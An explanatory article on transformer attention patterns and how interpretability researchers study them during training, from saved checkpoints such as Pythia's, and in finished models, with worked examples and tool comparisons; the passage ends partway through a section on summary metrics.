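# Watching attention patterns during training compared with analysing them in the finished model

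## Attention patterns and how training changes them

An attention pattern is a table of numbers inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. For each position in a text, the table shows how one component of the network divides its attention among the positions it can draw on. Researchers use these tables to work out how a model moves information around, and most of them look only at the finished model. But the tables change during training, sometimes abruptly, and researchers can follow those changes either during the run or afterwards from saved copies of the model.

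### From text to attention weights

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Feed-forward networks process each position separately, while attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer, carry information from one position to another. Because attention heads are the only part of a transformer that does this, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls it natural to study their patterns. The original transformer, built for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer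 and colleagues, 2017), had two stacks of six layers, with eight heads per attention module.

A head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To score a pair of positions, it takes the dot product of the query at one with the key at the other (multiply the entries pairwise, then add) and divides by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The result is the attention logit for that pair. A function called softmax then exponentiates every logit in a row and divides by the row's total, so that the weights are positive and each row sums to one. With all the queries stacked in a matrix Q and all the keys in a matrix K, the whole calculation is

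attention pattern = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The head's output at each position is the average of the value vectors under these weights. The pattern therefore shows where the head takes information from, but not what that information is, which depends on the value vectors.

The division by √d matters for training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. For the d of 64 that Vaswani and colleagues used, undivided scores would typically be around 8 in size. Softmax on scores that large puts nearly all the weight on one position, and its gradient, which training uses to adjust the network, almost vanishes.

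A language model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so the head sets the logit of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. This mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Models that do not generate text left to right, such as BERT, a 2018 model for analysing sentences, do not use it.

### A four-token example

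Take the text "the cat sat down", with one token per word, and an invented head with d = 4, so that √d = 2. Suppose the query at "down" has dot products of 2, 0, 6 and 0 with the four keys. Halving them gives logits of 1, 0, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1, 20.09 and 1, which add up to 24.80, and dividing by that total gives weights of 0.11, 0.04, 0.81 and 0.04. What the head adds at "down" is thus mostly the value vector of "sat". (Without the halving, "sat" would have taken 0.98 of the weight.)

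Doing the same for every row gives the full pattern. Rows are the positions that attend, columns the positions they attend to:

| | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1.00 | | | |
| **cat** | 0.95 | 0.05 | | |
| **sat** | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.07 | |
| **down** | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

A heatmap is this table with colours in place of numbers, for example dark for high weights and pale for low ones. The mask leaves the upper right triangle blank. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row gives no information about the head. In the other rows, the dark cells form a stripe just below the diagonal because each token attends mainly to the one before it.

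Real heatmaps are larger and messier. PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023) draws a head from the middle of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a sample of 256 tokens. The picture has a strong diagonal, meaning attention to the immediate neighbourhood, but the whole leftmost column is also filled in because every position gives some weight to the first token. Like any such picture, it shows only one input. The post reports that a head's pattern varies across many samples but stays recognisable. Readers can try their own sentences in the tool described in *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which runs GPT-2 in a web browser and displays its attention matrices.

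### The same head before and after training

At initialisation, before any training, a model's parameters are random numbers. People also call the parameters "weights", but they are stored in the model, whereas attention weights differ with every input.

- **Loss** is the number that training tries to reduce, for a language model usually a measure of how little probability it gave to the token that came next.
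- A **training step** is one small update of all the parameters, based on the loss over one batch of text.
- A **random seed** is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data.
- A **checkpoint** is a copy of the model's parameters saved at one step.
- **Pre-training** is the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict tokens across a huge general collection of text.
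- **Fine-tuning** continues the training on a smaller and more specific set of examples.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become likelier.

Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model for 100,000 steps of about 0.4 seconds each. The attention pattern on a given sentence can change at each step.

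Near initialisation, queries and keys have not yet learned to match in any useful way. When the logits are all close to zero, softmax spreads the weight evenly. The mathematical analysis in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) writes the limiting case out: row t gives 1/t to each of the first t positions. For the invented head above, that means:

| | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
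| **the** | 1.00 | | | |
| **cat** | 0.50 | 0.50 | | |
| **sat** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| **down** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Moving from this table to the peaked one requires a gap between logits, which must be larger in longer texts. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified case in which only one of T tokens matters and the others share the same logit. If the relevant token's logit exceeds theirs by Δ, its attention weight is 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^−Δ). With four tokens, a gap of 3 gives it a weight of 0.87. With 512 tokens, the same gap gives it less than 0.04, and raising its weight to half requires a gap of about 6.2.

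This also suggests why the change can be slow and then sudden. At the start, the relevant token has a weight of only 1/T, so it contributes little to the prediction compared with the other tokens combined. In the simplified model of Zucchet and colleagues, the matrix that processes the attended tokens must learn something from this weak signal before attending more to the right token improves the prediction. The added attention then strengthens the signal, and the matrix improves further. The loss stays on a plateau while this loop builds up and then drops sharply. Small two-layer transformers with ordinary attention behaved in a qualitatively similar way.

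Attention can sharpen during training and then spread out again, as *Focus and Dilution* (2026) shows by plotting a simplified transformer's attention on a single test sample at successive training steps. In the small-scale experiments of *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), several heads start out almost uniform, all learn to use the same position first, and later specialise in different positions. A head with an even pattern can still have learned something. PyTorch shows a second GPT-2 head, in the first layer, that spreads its attention very evenly after full training, and its output seems to consist largely of properties that all the tokens share. That heatmap alone doesn't show whether the head's attention stayed close to its initial pattern or moved away from it and later returned.

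### Kinds of head

All heads in a layer have the same architecture and are interchangeable at the start of training. Many then acquire recognisable roles, four of which come up repeatedly in work on training.

A **previous-token head**, like the trained head in the example, attends from each position to the one just before it. It copies information about each token into the next position.

An **induction head** finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by two properties, measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first, prefix matching, is the attention pattern just described. The second, copying, means that the head's output raises the model's score for the token it attends to. Random tokens make a good test because a model cannot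 continue them from its knowledge of common phrases.

Some attention heads follow grammatical relations. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) examined the 144 heads of a BERT model and found individual heads that pick out the direct object of a verb, or the determiner of a noun, with over 75% accuracy. The model was pre-trained without labels for these relations.

An **attention sink** is a position, usually the first token, that receives a great deal of attention whatever it contains. The filled left column in the GPT-2 heatmap is a mild case. Barbero and colleagues found that in Llama 405B, a large open model, almost 80% of the attention on a typical prompt goes to the marker that opens the text. They argue that sinks are useful because they let a head do almost nothing. One head in the model Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the opening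 marker otherwise. The marker's value vector is very small, so in the second case the head adds almost nothing to the current position. Sinks make heatmaps harder to interpret, because the most conspicuous column may mark the place where the least is happening. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists this difficulty among the drawbacks of sinks.

### Tracing an induction head

The induction head needs a more detailed explanation because it requires two heads in two layers and because much research on training concerns it. Suppose "A B" appears earlier in the text and the current token is a second "A". The task is to predict "B".

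1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of "B" attends one step back, to the first "A". It writes information about "A" into B's position, which now carries, in effect, the note "the token before me was A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "A" that matches keys carrying that note. The key at B's position fits, so its logit is high and most of the weight goes there.
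3. The head copies B's value to the current position, and the model's probability for "B" as the next token goes up.

The first step is necessary. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that "B" and the second "A" initially share no information, so a single layer of ordinary attention has nothing to match on. The procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the same steps favour "sat", then "on", and so on through the sentence.

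An induction head is easy to spot on a heatmap. If a random sequence of length L appears twice, every token in the second copy attends to the position L − 1 places back, and the dark cells form a long stripe parallel to the diagonal. The previous-token head also produces a stripe, one place below the diagonal. Neither heatmap shows that the induction head's stripe depends on the previous-token head.

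### Switching parts off and swapping them

Researchers can test whether a model depends on a component by **ablation**, which means switching the component off, often by setting its output to zero, and measuring what the model loses. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers ablated all the induction heads in three language models that had to learn the regularities of an artificial token sequence from the sequence itself. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so something else in it was helping. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. This control matters because removing parts of a network may do damage for reasons unrelated to their supposed function.

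**Patching** replaces an internal value, such as a head's output or its whole attention pattern, with the corresponding value from another run of the model. The other run usually uses an altered input, though it can also use a different checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the effect as the model's performance on the original run minus its performance with the replacement in place. A large difference means that the value mattered for that input.

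### What the finished pattern leaves out

A researcher can learn a good deal from the final model alone, using heatmaps, ablation and patching. Naomi Saphra, a persistent critic of studying only the final model, accepts this in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She agrees, for instance, that one can claim a certain neuron responds to a certain property without knowing the training history. She objects to inferring why a model has a structure from what the structure does, because it may have served a purpose early in training and lost it since, as the human tailbone did in evolution. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gives the example of image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but when researchers prevented such neurons from developing during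 training, the classifiers performed better.

If a finished model fails at a task when its induction heads are ablated, then it now needs those heads for the task. As Barez and colleagues note, this does not establish that the formation of the heads caused the ability. To test that, one would want to know at least whether the heads and the ability appeared together during training, and ideally what happens when someone changes the conditions under which the heads form.

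Watching attention patterns develop during training does not replace experiments, as Saphra herself says, and recording that development takes extra resources. So for any given finding about attention, it is fair to ask what we can learn from how the pattern developed that we can't learn from the final pattern.

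## Three ways to look: during the run, at saved checkpoints, and at the end

How much researchers can learn about a pattern's development depends on what they recorded. Usually nobody was watching the run, even though a graph with training steps on the horizontal axis can suggest that somebody was.

### The three procedures

**Live viewing** means computing attention patterns, or numbers derived from them, and showing them during the run, while people can still change it. It usually uses a probe set, a fixed collection of inputs. At regular intervals, say every 100 steps, the training program runs the current model on the probe set, records the patterns of the chosen heads, displays them and continues training. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the patterns comes from the model. The program can also take patterns from the training batch, but those also change because the text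 is different at every step. Large runs usually compute attention with a fused kernel such as FlashAttention, which never stores the full pattern in memory, so a live display needs a separate calculation.

**Checkpoint analysis** means running saved checkpoints on chosen inputs after the fact to reconstruct how attention changed. For example, *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) trained a 24-layer transformer, with one head per layer, on an artificial retrieval task for 6,400 steps and saved a checkpoint every 80 steps. The author first worked out by hand which heads in the trained model pass information to which positions, then measured the average attention along each of those routes at every checkpoint, using 32 input sequences. The author dated each route to the point when its average attention rose above 0.5.

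**Final-model analysis** studies the finished model without using its training history. Researchers can use heatmaps, ablation and patching on as many inputs as they like. This is still the usual approach, as Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*.

Some practices don't fit neatly into one category. A team that examines each checkpoint as soon as it is saved, during the run, is doing live viewing at long intervals. If a team logs attention every 100 steps but reads the log only after the run ends, it gets the same record as a live viewer but can't act on it during the run.

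### Same parameters, same input, same pattern

An attention pattern depends on two things:

attention pattern at step t = f(parameters at step t, input)

The learning rate and the earlier batches affect the attention pattern only through the parameters. So loading a checkpoint saved at step 2,000 and running it on the probe set gives the same pattern that a live view would have shown at that step.

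Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, can also apply to attention weights. The model then trains with patterns that have random gaps. Dropout would normally be switched off for a live view on a probe set, so the patterns shown there would not have these gaps.

The other qualification is that storing checkpoints at low numerical precision can distort the results. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a browser tool with a slider that moves through a model's saved checkpoints. It displays the logit lens, which shows the token the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, rather than attention. The paper compares several number formats with full 32-bit calculation on a small model with 70 million parameters. Storing the parameters in 16 bits and calculating in 32 left every top prediction unchanged. With the cruder of two 8-bit formats,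 the final layer's top predictions matched the 32-bit ones 88% of the time at step 8,000 but only 52% at step 143,000. Someone who used that format to save space would see a trend over training that came partly from the compression.

A similar problem affects attention measurements early in training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) had to use 32-bit numbers for one model's early checkpoints because the baseline attention values were too small for the 16-bit format, which made the ratios computed from them undefined.

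With the right precision, live viewing has three remaining advantages. It can cover the steps between checkpoints, it can use the exact training batches, and it happens early enough for someone to act.

### A pattern that lasts 700 steps

How much happens between checkpoints depends on the schedule. Much of the research on attention during training uses Pythia, a family of open language models that the research group EleutherAI released for this purpose. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, saved 154 checkpoints of each model, at steps 0 and 1, then at each doubling up to step 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run about 300 billion. Anyone can download the checkpoints from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where each has its own branch, according to the model card *pythia 70m*.

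| Stretch of training | Checkpoints | Gap in steps | Gap in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 512 | 11 | 1, growing to 256 | up to 0.5 billion |
| Between 512 and 1,000 | none | 488 | 1.0 billion |
| Steps 1,000 to 5,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| Steps 6,000 to 143,000 | 138 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion |

The saved checkpoints cover the first few hundred steps well, and also the long later part of the run, at least for changes that take many thousands of steps. Coverage is thin from about step 512 to step 5,000. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) notes that induction heads and several other kinds of head form in Pythia models between roughly steps 1,000 and 5,000. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At Pythia's batch size, that window would run from about step 1,190 to step 2,380 and contain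 only one checkpoint, at step 2,000.

Suppose a head in a Pythia model attends to the previous token only from step 2,100 to step 2,800. The model would process about 1.5 billion tokens during those steps, but researchers working from the published checkpoints would miss the pattern, because the nearest checkpoints are from steps 2,000 and 3,000.

Saved checkpoints can miss a short-lived attention pattern. If checkpoints are G steps apart and a pattern starts at a random moment and lasts D steps, with D smaller than G, the chance that it is present at a checkpoint is D/G. A pattern that lasts 700 steps, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, has a 70% chance of being seen and a 30% chance of being missed. Once D reaches G, the pattern will be present at one checkpoint or more. When D is smaller than G, though, a researcher will see the pattern at most once, which gives little information about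 when it began or ended and might easily be taken for noise.

A live view that measured every 100 steps would catch the pattern eight times. One that measured every 1,000 steps, at the same steps as the checkpoints, would miss it too. A more frequent view would also miss it if it displayed the wrong heads. Checkpoints have the advantage that a researcher who thinks of a new measurement years later can apply it to every saved copy of the model, while a live record contains only what somebody decided to record.

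It may also be possible to recover the missing steps by loading the checkpoint from step 2,000, repeating the training up to step 3,000 on the same data and saving far more often. This would require the optimiser's internal state as well as the parameters, and rounding differences could make the repeat drift away from the original. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that restart a run several times from one checkpoint with different random noise. Restarts from early checkpoints may end in quite different solutions, while restarts from later ones tend to end in closely related ones. A faithful repeat should drift less than these restarts because it keeps the order of the data, but it could still drift because step 2,000 of 143,000 is early. Someone must also first suspect that something happened in the gap. A bump in the loss might be a clue if the pattern affected the loss enough.

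Additional runs can also fill the gaps. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more Pythia models at each of five sizes, with new random seeds and the same checkpoint schedule. If the start of the 700-step pattern shifted at random by a thousand steps or so between runs, three runs would all miss it only about 3% of the time, but if it always began near step 2,100, extra runs would not help. How much the timing varies seems to depend on what one measures. Van der Wal and colleagues found that broad phases of training were highly consistent across seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia models of the same size acquired narrower skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, at quite different times.

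### Dates from checkpoints

The gaps between checkpoints also limit how precisely a change can be dated. Baherwani and colleagues estimate when a skill appears by taking the midpoint between the first checkpoint that has it and the one before. After step 1,000, this estimate can be off by up to 500 steps. To avoid testing all 154 checkpoints, they used binary search, which needs only about eight tests. It tests a checkpoint in the middle, discards the half of the run that cannot contain the change, and repeats on the other half.

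Binary search is reliable only if a model keeps a skill once it has acquired it. Baherwani and colleagues checked this for their tasks, but it isn't always true. Okada and colleagues gave a 70-million-parameter Pythia model the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, fell from the top for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and later recovered. It was the top prediction at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints they displayed. A binary search on this prompt could return the wrong step with nothing to indicate the error.

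Claims that a change was "sudden" need the same care. Xu sampled about ten checkpoints from each of three models with roughly one billion parameters. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that mainly attend to the first token rose from 7% to 70% between consecutive samples, which Xu calls a sharp transition. But those samples are 70,000 steps apart. The rise could have looked quite gradual in samples taken every few thousand steps, and only checkpoints from within the gap would settle it.

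Some public releases also leave out the earliest part of training. The first public checkpoint comes after 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and after 20 billion for OLMoE, a related model. Xu dates OLMoE's induction heads to 20 billion tokens, but they may have formed long before that, since no earlier checkpoint is public.

### The training batches and the chance to act

Someone watching a run live can see the attention patterns on the text that the model is learning from, which might matter if one strange batch disrupts the run. Checkpoint analysis can do some of this too if the training records are good. Biderman and colleagues published a script that reproduces the order of Pythia's training data, so researchers can see the batch used at any step. Running the checkpoint from step 2,000 on the next batch gives the patterns that the model computed in training, apart from differences due to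 dropout and rounding. This can't be done for the batch at step 2,500, because the model's parameters at that step are not available. Few models come with records like these. In Biderman and colleagues' 2023 comparison, GPT-2 had one public checkpoint per model, OPT had two, BLOOM eight and GPT-Neo 30.

The chance to act during the run is harder to replace with later analysis. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) shows attention maps at successive steps from a successful and a failed run of a small GPT model. Attention stays distributed over different positions in the successful run but gradually concentrates in a few in the failed one. Someone who saw that happening could stop the run, lower the learning rate or return to an earlier checkpoint. They could still go back and try the same remedies if they found the problem afterwards, but they would already have used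 the compute for the steps that followed. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that starts to memorise sensitive text, where developers could change the data before the memorisation sets in.

So far this is mostly a prospect. Barez and colleagues describe a complete system as one that monitors some quantity, fixes an acceptable range for it in advance, intervenes when it leaves that range, and then checks that the intervention worked. They found no published system that does all of this at scale. They also report that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs inside models is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, decide what to measure, and then trace that measurement back through saved checkpoints. A sign found this way was present during training, but someone watching at the time might not have picked it out from everything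 else that was changing.

Most published findings about attention "during training" come from analysing saved checkpoints, not from watching the run live. Examples are the work on Pythia by Tigges, van der Wal, Baherwani and their colleagues, and Xu's comparison of three models. The results would have been the same if nobody had looked at these models until training ended.

### The path to the final weights

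Checkpoints are useful because the finished weights don't reveal how a head developed, and heads with different histories can look alike at the end of training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) follows heads that finish training as function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Many of them scored high as induction heads earlier in training and then gradually lost that behaviour. A low induction score in the finished model doesn't distinguish these heads from ones that never did induction.

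Checkpoint analysis can also miss heads that matter early and then drop out. This happens when researchers find the important heads in the finished model and trace them backwards, a common procedure used in the 24-layer example above. Even with a checkpoint at every step, they would miss the 700-step pattern if they measured only the heads that looked important at the end. Xu avoided the problem by testing every head afresh at each sampled checkpoint. Of the heads that were induction heads either at the time of formation or at the end, only about a third were induction heads at both points.

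Analysing a finished model can still show much about how it worked earlier in training. Tigges and colleagues studied how Pythia models identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over. The overall procedure, in which some heads detect the repeated name and others use that information to copy the remaining one, stayed much the same once it had formed. Someone who analysed only the finished model would have got the procedure right for most of the run but some of the heads wrong. The detailed evidence comes from one simple task in one family of models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may behave differently.

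### What the finished model can show

Final-model analysis has also improved a lot. Early tools displayed one input at a time. BertViz, probably the best known, draws lines between the words of a sentence, with stronger lines for higher attention weights. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that with such tools, an analyst has to go through inputs one by one to check whether a head behaves consistently. The tool it introduces collects the queries and keys that a head produces on many inputs and plots them in one picture, so that a query tends to lie close to the keys it attends to. Queries and keys often form two separate clouds, so the tool shifts all the keys by the same vector to bring the clouds together. The shift changes every logit in a row by the same amount, so the weights after softmax stay the same.

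Yeh and colleagues interviewed five researchers, one of whom wanted help with training runs, which often fail for reasons that are hard to understand. They tried out AttentionViz on BERT, GPT-2 and an image model, all already trained.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a more powerful tool, which they built at Anthropic and used on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's older small models. A typical investigation with it has three steps.

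1. The researcher picks a head from a scatter plot of all the heads, using a metric such as how strongly each behaves like an induction head on ordinary text. Heads with extreme values are often doing something interpretable.
2. They browse the head's attention patterns on many examples from a large dataset, grouped by how high the attention weights get.
3. They ask which features account for the attention between two positions. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to some recognisable property of the text. HeadVis splits the attention logit into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, and does a similar calculation for the information that the head then moves.

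One head, for example, attended from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The most important pair of features was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head was doing a kind of induction in which the earlier word only has to rhyme with the current one.

Another head had three unrelated functions. Previous work at Anthropic had studied its role in measuring the width of a line of text, for which it attends from one line break to the previous one. On broader data, Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the two tokens that make up a year, attending from "776" back to "1" in 1776, for example. Its third function is to connect the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three functions, which together covered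 most of the examples the team looked at.

This also matters for the other two approaches. Anyone who had followed this head through training with a probe set about line widths would have had a complete history of one job and no idea of the others. Measuring more often doesn't make the inputs more varied, and varied inputs are easiest to test on a finished model. But the finished model doesn't show whether the head learned its three jobs together or one after another.

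HeadVis has limits that do not depend on when in training it is used. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cut-off that had not been apparent from the heatmaps or the features. Heads in the middle layers are even harder to interpret. One attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word "a", apparently because an earlier head had moved information about Zambia to that position. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, but a researcher looking only at the word "a" would have had no reason to try this. *Progress on Attention*, an earlier update from the same company by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the main unsolved problem as understanding why models attend where they do. Examining more checkpoints would not by itself solve that problem, because it arises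 at every checkpoint.

Tools with a time axis are still rare. Okada and colleagues compared theirs with eight other interactive systems and found only two that let users move through training, one of which works only with checkpoints on the user's own machine. *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished blog post, is more directly about attention. Its animations cover all 384 heads of a Pythia model across all 154 checkpoints, showing statistics of the matrices that produce the attention logits, such as how widely the entries vary. Some heads stay near their initial values for a long time and then change rapidly. But the post runs no text through the model, so the animations show when a head's parameters change but not where the head attends.

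## Pictures and summary numbers for attention over time

A Pythia model with 384 heads and 154 checkpoints gives 59,136 heatmaps for a single probe text. That is too many to look through, so researchers either work in a setting where a few pictures are enough or reduce each pattern to a number and plot it against training steps.

### Speech synthesis and the diagonal

People who train speech synthesisers have watched attention plots during training for years. In Tacotron, a system from 2017, an encoder reads the characters of a text and a decoder produces the sound frame by frame, using attention to choose which characters to draw on. Tacotron is a recurrent network, not a transformer, but its attention pattern is the same kind of table, with frames attending to characters. Speakers read a text from beginning to end, so the right pattern is known in advance. Attention should move steadily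 from the first character to the last, which appears in the plot as a diagonal line.

*End to End Bangla Speech Synthesis* (2021) saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and, for each one, synthesised some speech and drew the attention plot, known in the field as an alignment plot, together with the loss. It treated a more diagonal plot as a sign of a better model, and found its best checkpoint after 228,000 steps. *A Transfer Learning End-to-End ArabicText-To-Speech (TTS) Deep Architecture* (2020) also uses the plot as a measure of quality. Its model began to align after about 40 epochs (passes through the training data), and some pronunciation errors and unwanted pauses disappeared as the alignment improved.

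Forum discussions show how people use these plots. In *Attention weights of Graves Attention get decreased and reach zero value*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, a developer who had switched to a different attention mechanism feared the weights were vanishing. Another user asked for the figures from TensorBoard, a program that displays measurements from a run, saw that they came from step 100, and advised the developer to wait. In *Mimic2 custom training produces "horizontal high line" line in alignment graph*, users of the voice assistant Mycroft compared plots from two programs at 35,000 and 50,000 steps. If the audio frames run along the horizontal axis, a horizontal line means attention stays on one part of the text while the audio continues.

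This is the simplest form of live viewing. The developer could make the same plots later from saved checkpoints, but wants to know now whether to wait or stop the run.

A diagonal attention map does not guarantee good speech. *Emotional End-to-End Neural Speech Synthesizer* (2017) calls the link between sharp alignment and speech quality a conjecture. In newer systems built on transformers, the viewer also has to know which attention heads to check. *Improving Robustness of LLM-based Speech Synthesis by Learning Monotonic Alignment* (2024) reports that only certain heads develop the diagonal, that they can take a long time to do so, and that errors in it cause missing or repeated words. Even so, *M3-TTS* (2025) still presents a roughly diagonal attention map as evidence that its model matches text to speech.

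Some developers have turned the visual check into a number and trained the model to reduce it. *Many-to-Many Voice Transformer Network* (2020), which converts one speaker's voice into another's, multiplies each attention weight by a penalty and averages the results. For position n of N in the source and position m of M in the output, the penalty is

1 − exp(−(n/N − m/M)² / 2ν²)

The penalty is zero on the diagonal and approaches one far from it, and ν sets how quickly it grows. With ν = 0.3, for example, the penalty is 0.75 for attention that is off by half the length of the recording. A diagonal plot from a run trained with this penalty is weaker evidence that the model learned the alignment on its own, because the training pushed attention towards the diagonal directly.

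### A transformer small enough to draw

Nobody knows beforehand what attention patterns most heads in a language model should have. *Clustering Head* (Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes, 2024) makes the problem manageable by using a smaller model, whose internal vectors have only two entries each and so can be plotted as points on a plane. Its "visual sandbox" makes videos of how these points, the attention weights, the loss and the regions in which the model gives each answer change during training. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the same main findings on the same task.

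The task is to add up the first 5 of 12 tokens and give the remainder after division by a small number. When the tokens are 0s and 1s and the divisor is 2, the remainder is 1 if the first five tokens contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The answer doesn't depend on the order of those five tokens or on the other seven.

An ideal solution attends evenly to the first five positions and ignores the rest. The attention output then depends only on the number of ones, from zero to five, so all possible inputs fall into six clusters. The feed-forward network only has to assign each cluster to an answer. Odonnat and colleagues call this kind of attention circuit a **clustering head**.

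The trained models often came close to this without matching it. In many of them, some attention still went to the irrelevant tokens, but the value matrix mapped those tokens to nearly the same point, so it made no difference which ones they were. Someone looking only at the heatmap would have seen the misplaced attention but not how the rest of the model corrected for it.

The loss typically fell in two stages. In one run, the points for different inputs had no clear structure at epoch 244 but had formed clusters by epoch 260, after the first drop. The feed-forward network then learned to classify the clusters, and the loss dropped again around epoch 365. The parameters moved abruptly in the first stage, while those of the feed-forward network changed steadily in the second. The loss curve doesn't show which part of the model was learning at each drop.

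The videos also suggest two causes for the brief jumps in the loss, known as **loss spikes**. One is normalisation, which divides a vector by its length. Suppose an update moves a vector by just 0.02, from (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0). After normalisation, the vector flips from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), which reverses any attention score computed from it. The other cause is that the feed-forward network's boundaries between answers sometimes ran very close to the clusters. Between epochs 642 and 643 of one run, the points shifted slightly, some of them crossed a boundary, and the loss spiked. Odonnat and colleagues suggest smoothing the normalisation near zero, but leave larger-scale tests of such remedies to later work. They saw similar spikes, and the same two stages, in models with longer vectors.

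Saved checkpoints would have shown all of this without anyone watching the run, if they were close enough together. Capturing the spikes would require one per epoch. The attention pattern after 1,000 epochs also strongly resembled the random pattern at the start, so the starting parameters had helped determine which version of the solution the model found. Seeing this resemblance took only two copies of the model.

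### One cell for each head

With larger models, researchers can draw a grid in which each cell's colour shows a single score for one head. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) does this for the 144 heads of a small GPT-2 model at five points in training. The grids show that heads with high induction scores appeared mainly in layers six to nine. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) uses 6 × 6 grids from four checkpoints to compare two arithmetic tasks. Each cell shows how much accuracy falls when one head's output is replaced by its average over the batch, and the mean difference between two grids measures how far the tasks rely on different heads.

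Systems for image networks had to solve this problem earlier. In *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) handled training logs of several terabytes by showing many small charts side by side, first for whole layers and then, on request, for the filters inside them. The engineers they worked with had little use for individual parameter values and wanted statistics at several levels of detail. The same approach suits attention, with a curve for each layer, then one for each head, and a heatmap only for the heads that stand out.

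### Five summary numbers

A summary number for attention can change during the loss plateaus described earlier. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) identifies slow learning of the right attention pattern as a main cause of such plateaus in small transformers. Researchers mostly plot five summary numbers.

**Attention entropy** measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For one row of the pattern, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on,

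H = −Σ wⱼ ln wⱼ

If attention is spread evenly over 8 positions, every weight is 0.125 and the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If one position has a weight of 0.93 and the other seven have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.39 nats, with 0.07 from the large weight and 0.32 from the small ones combined. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of positions, which is 8 in the even case and about 1.5 in the concentrated one. A head's entropy is usually averaged over rows and probe texts. Entropy does not depend on which position has the high weight, so a previous-token head and a head fixed on the first token can have the same entropy.

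The **induction score** measures how much attention goes where an induction head should send it. Mistry and colleagues define it as

I = Σ aᵢⱼtᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, and tᵢⱼ is 1 if the token just before j is the same as the token at i, and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all pairs of positions.

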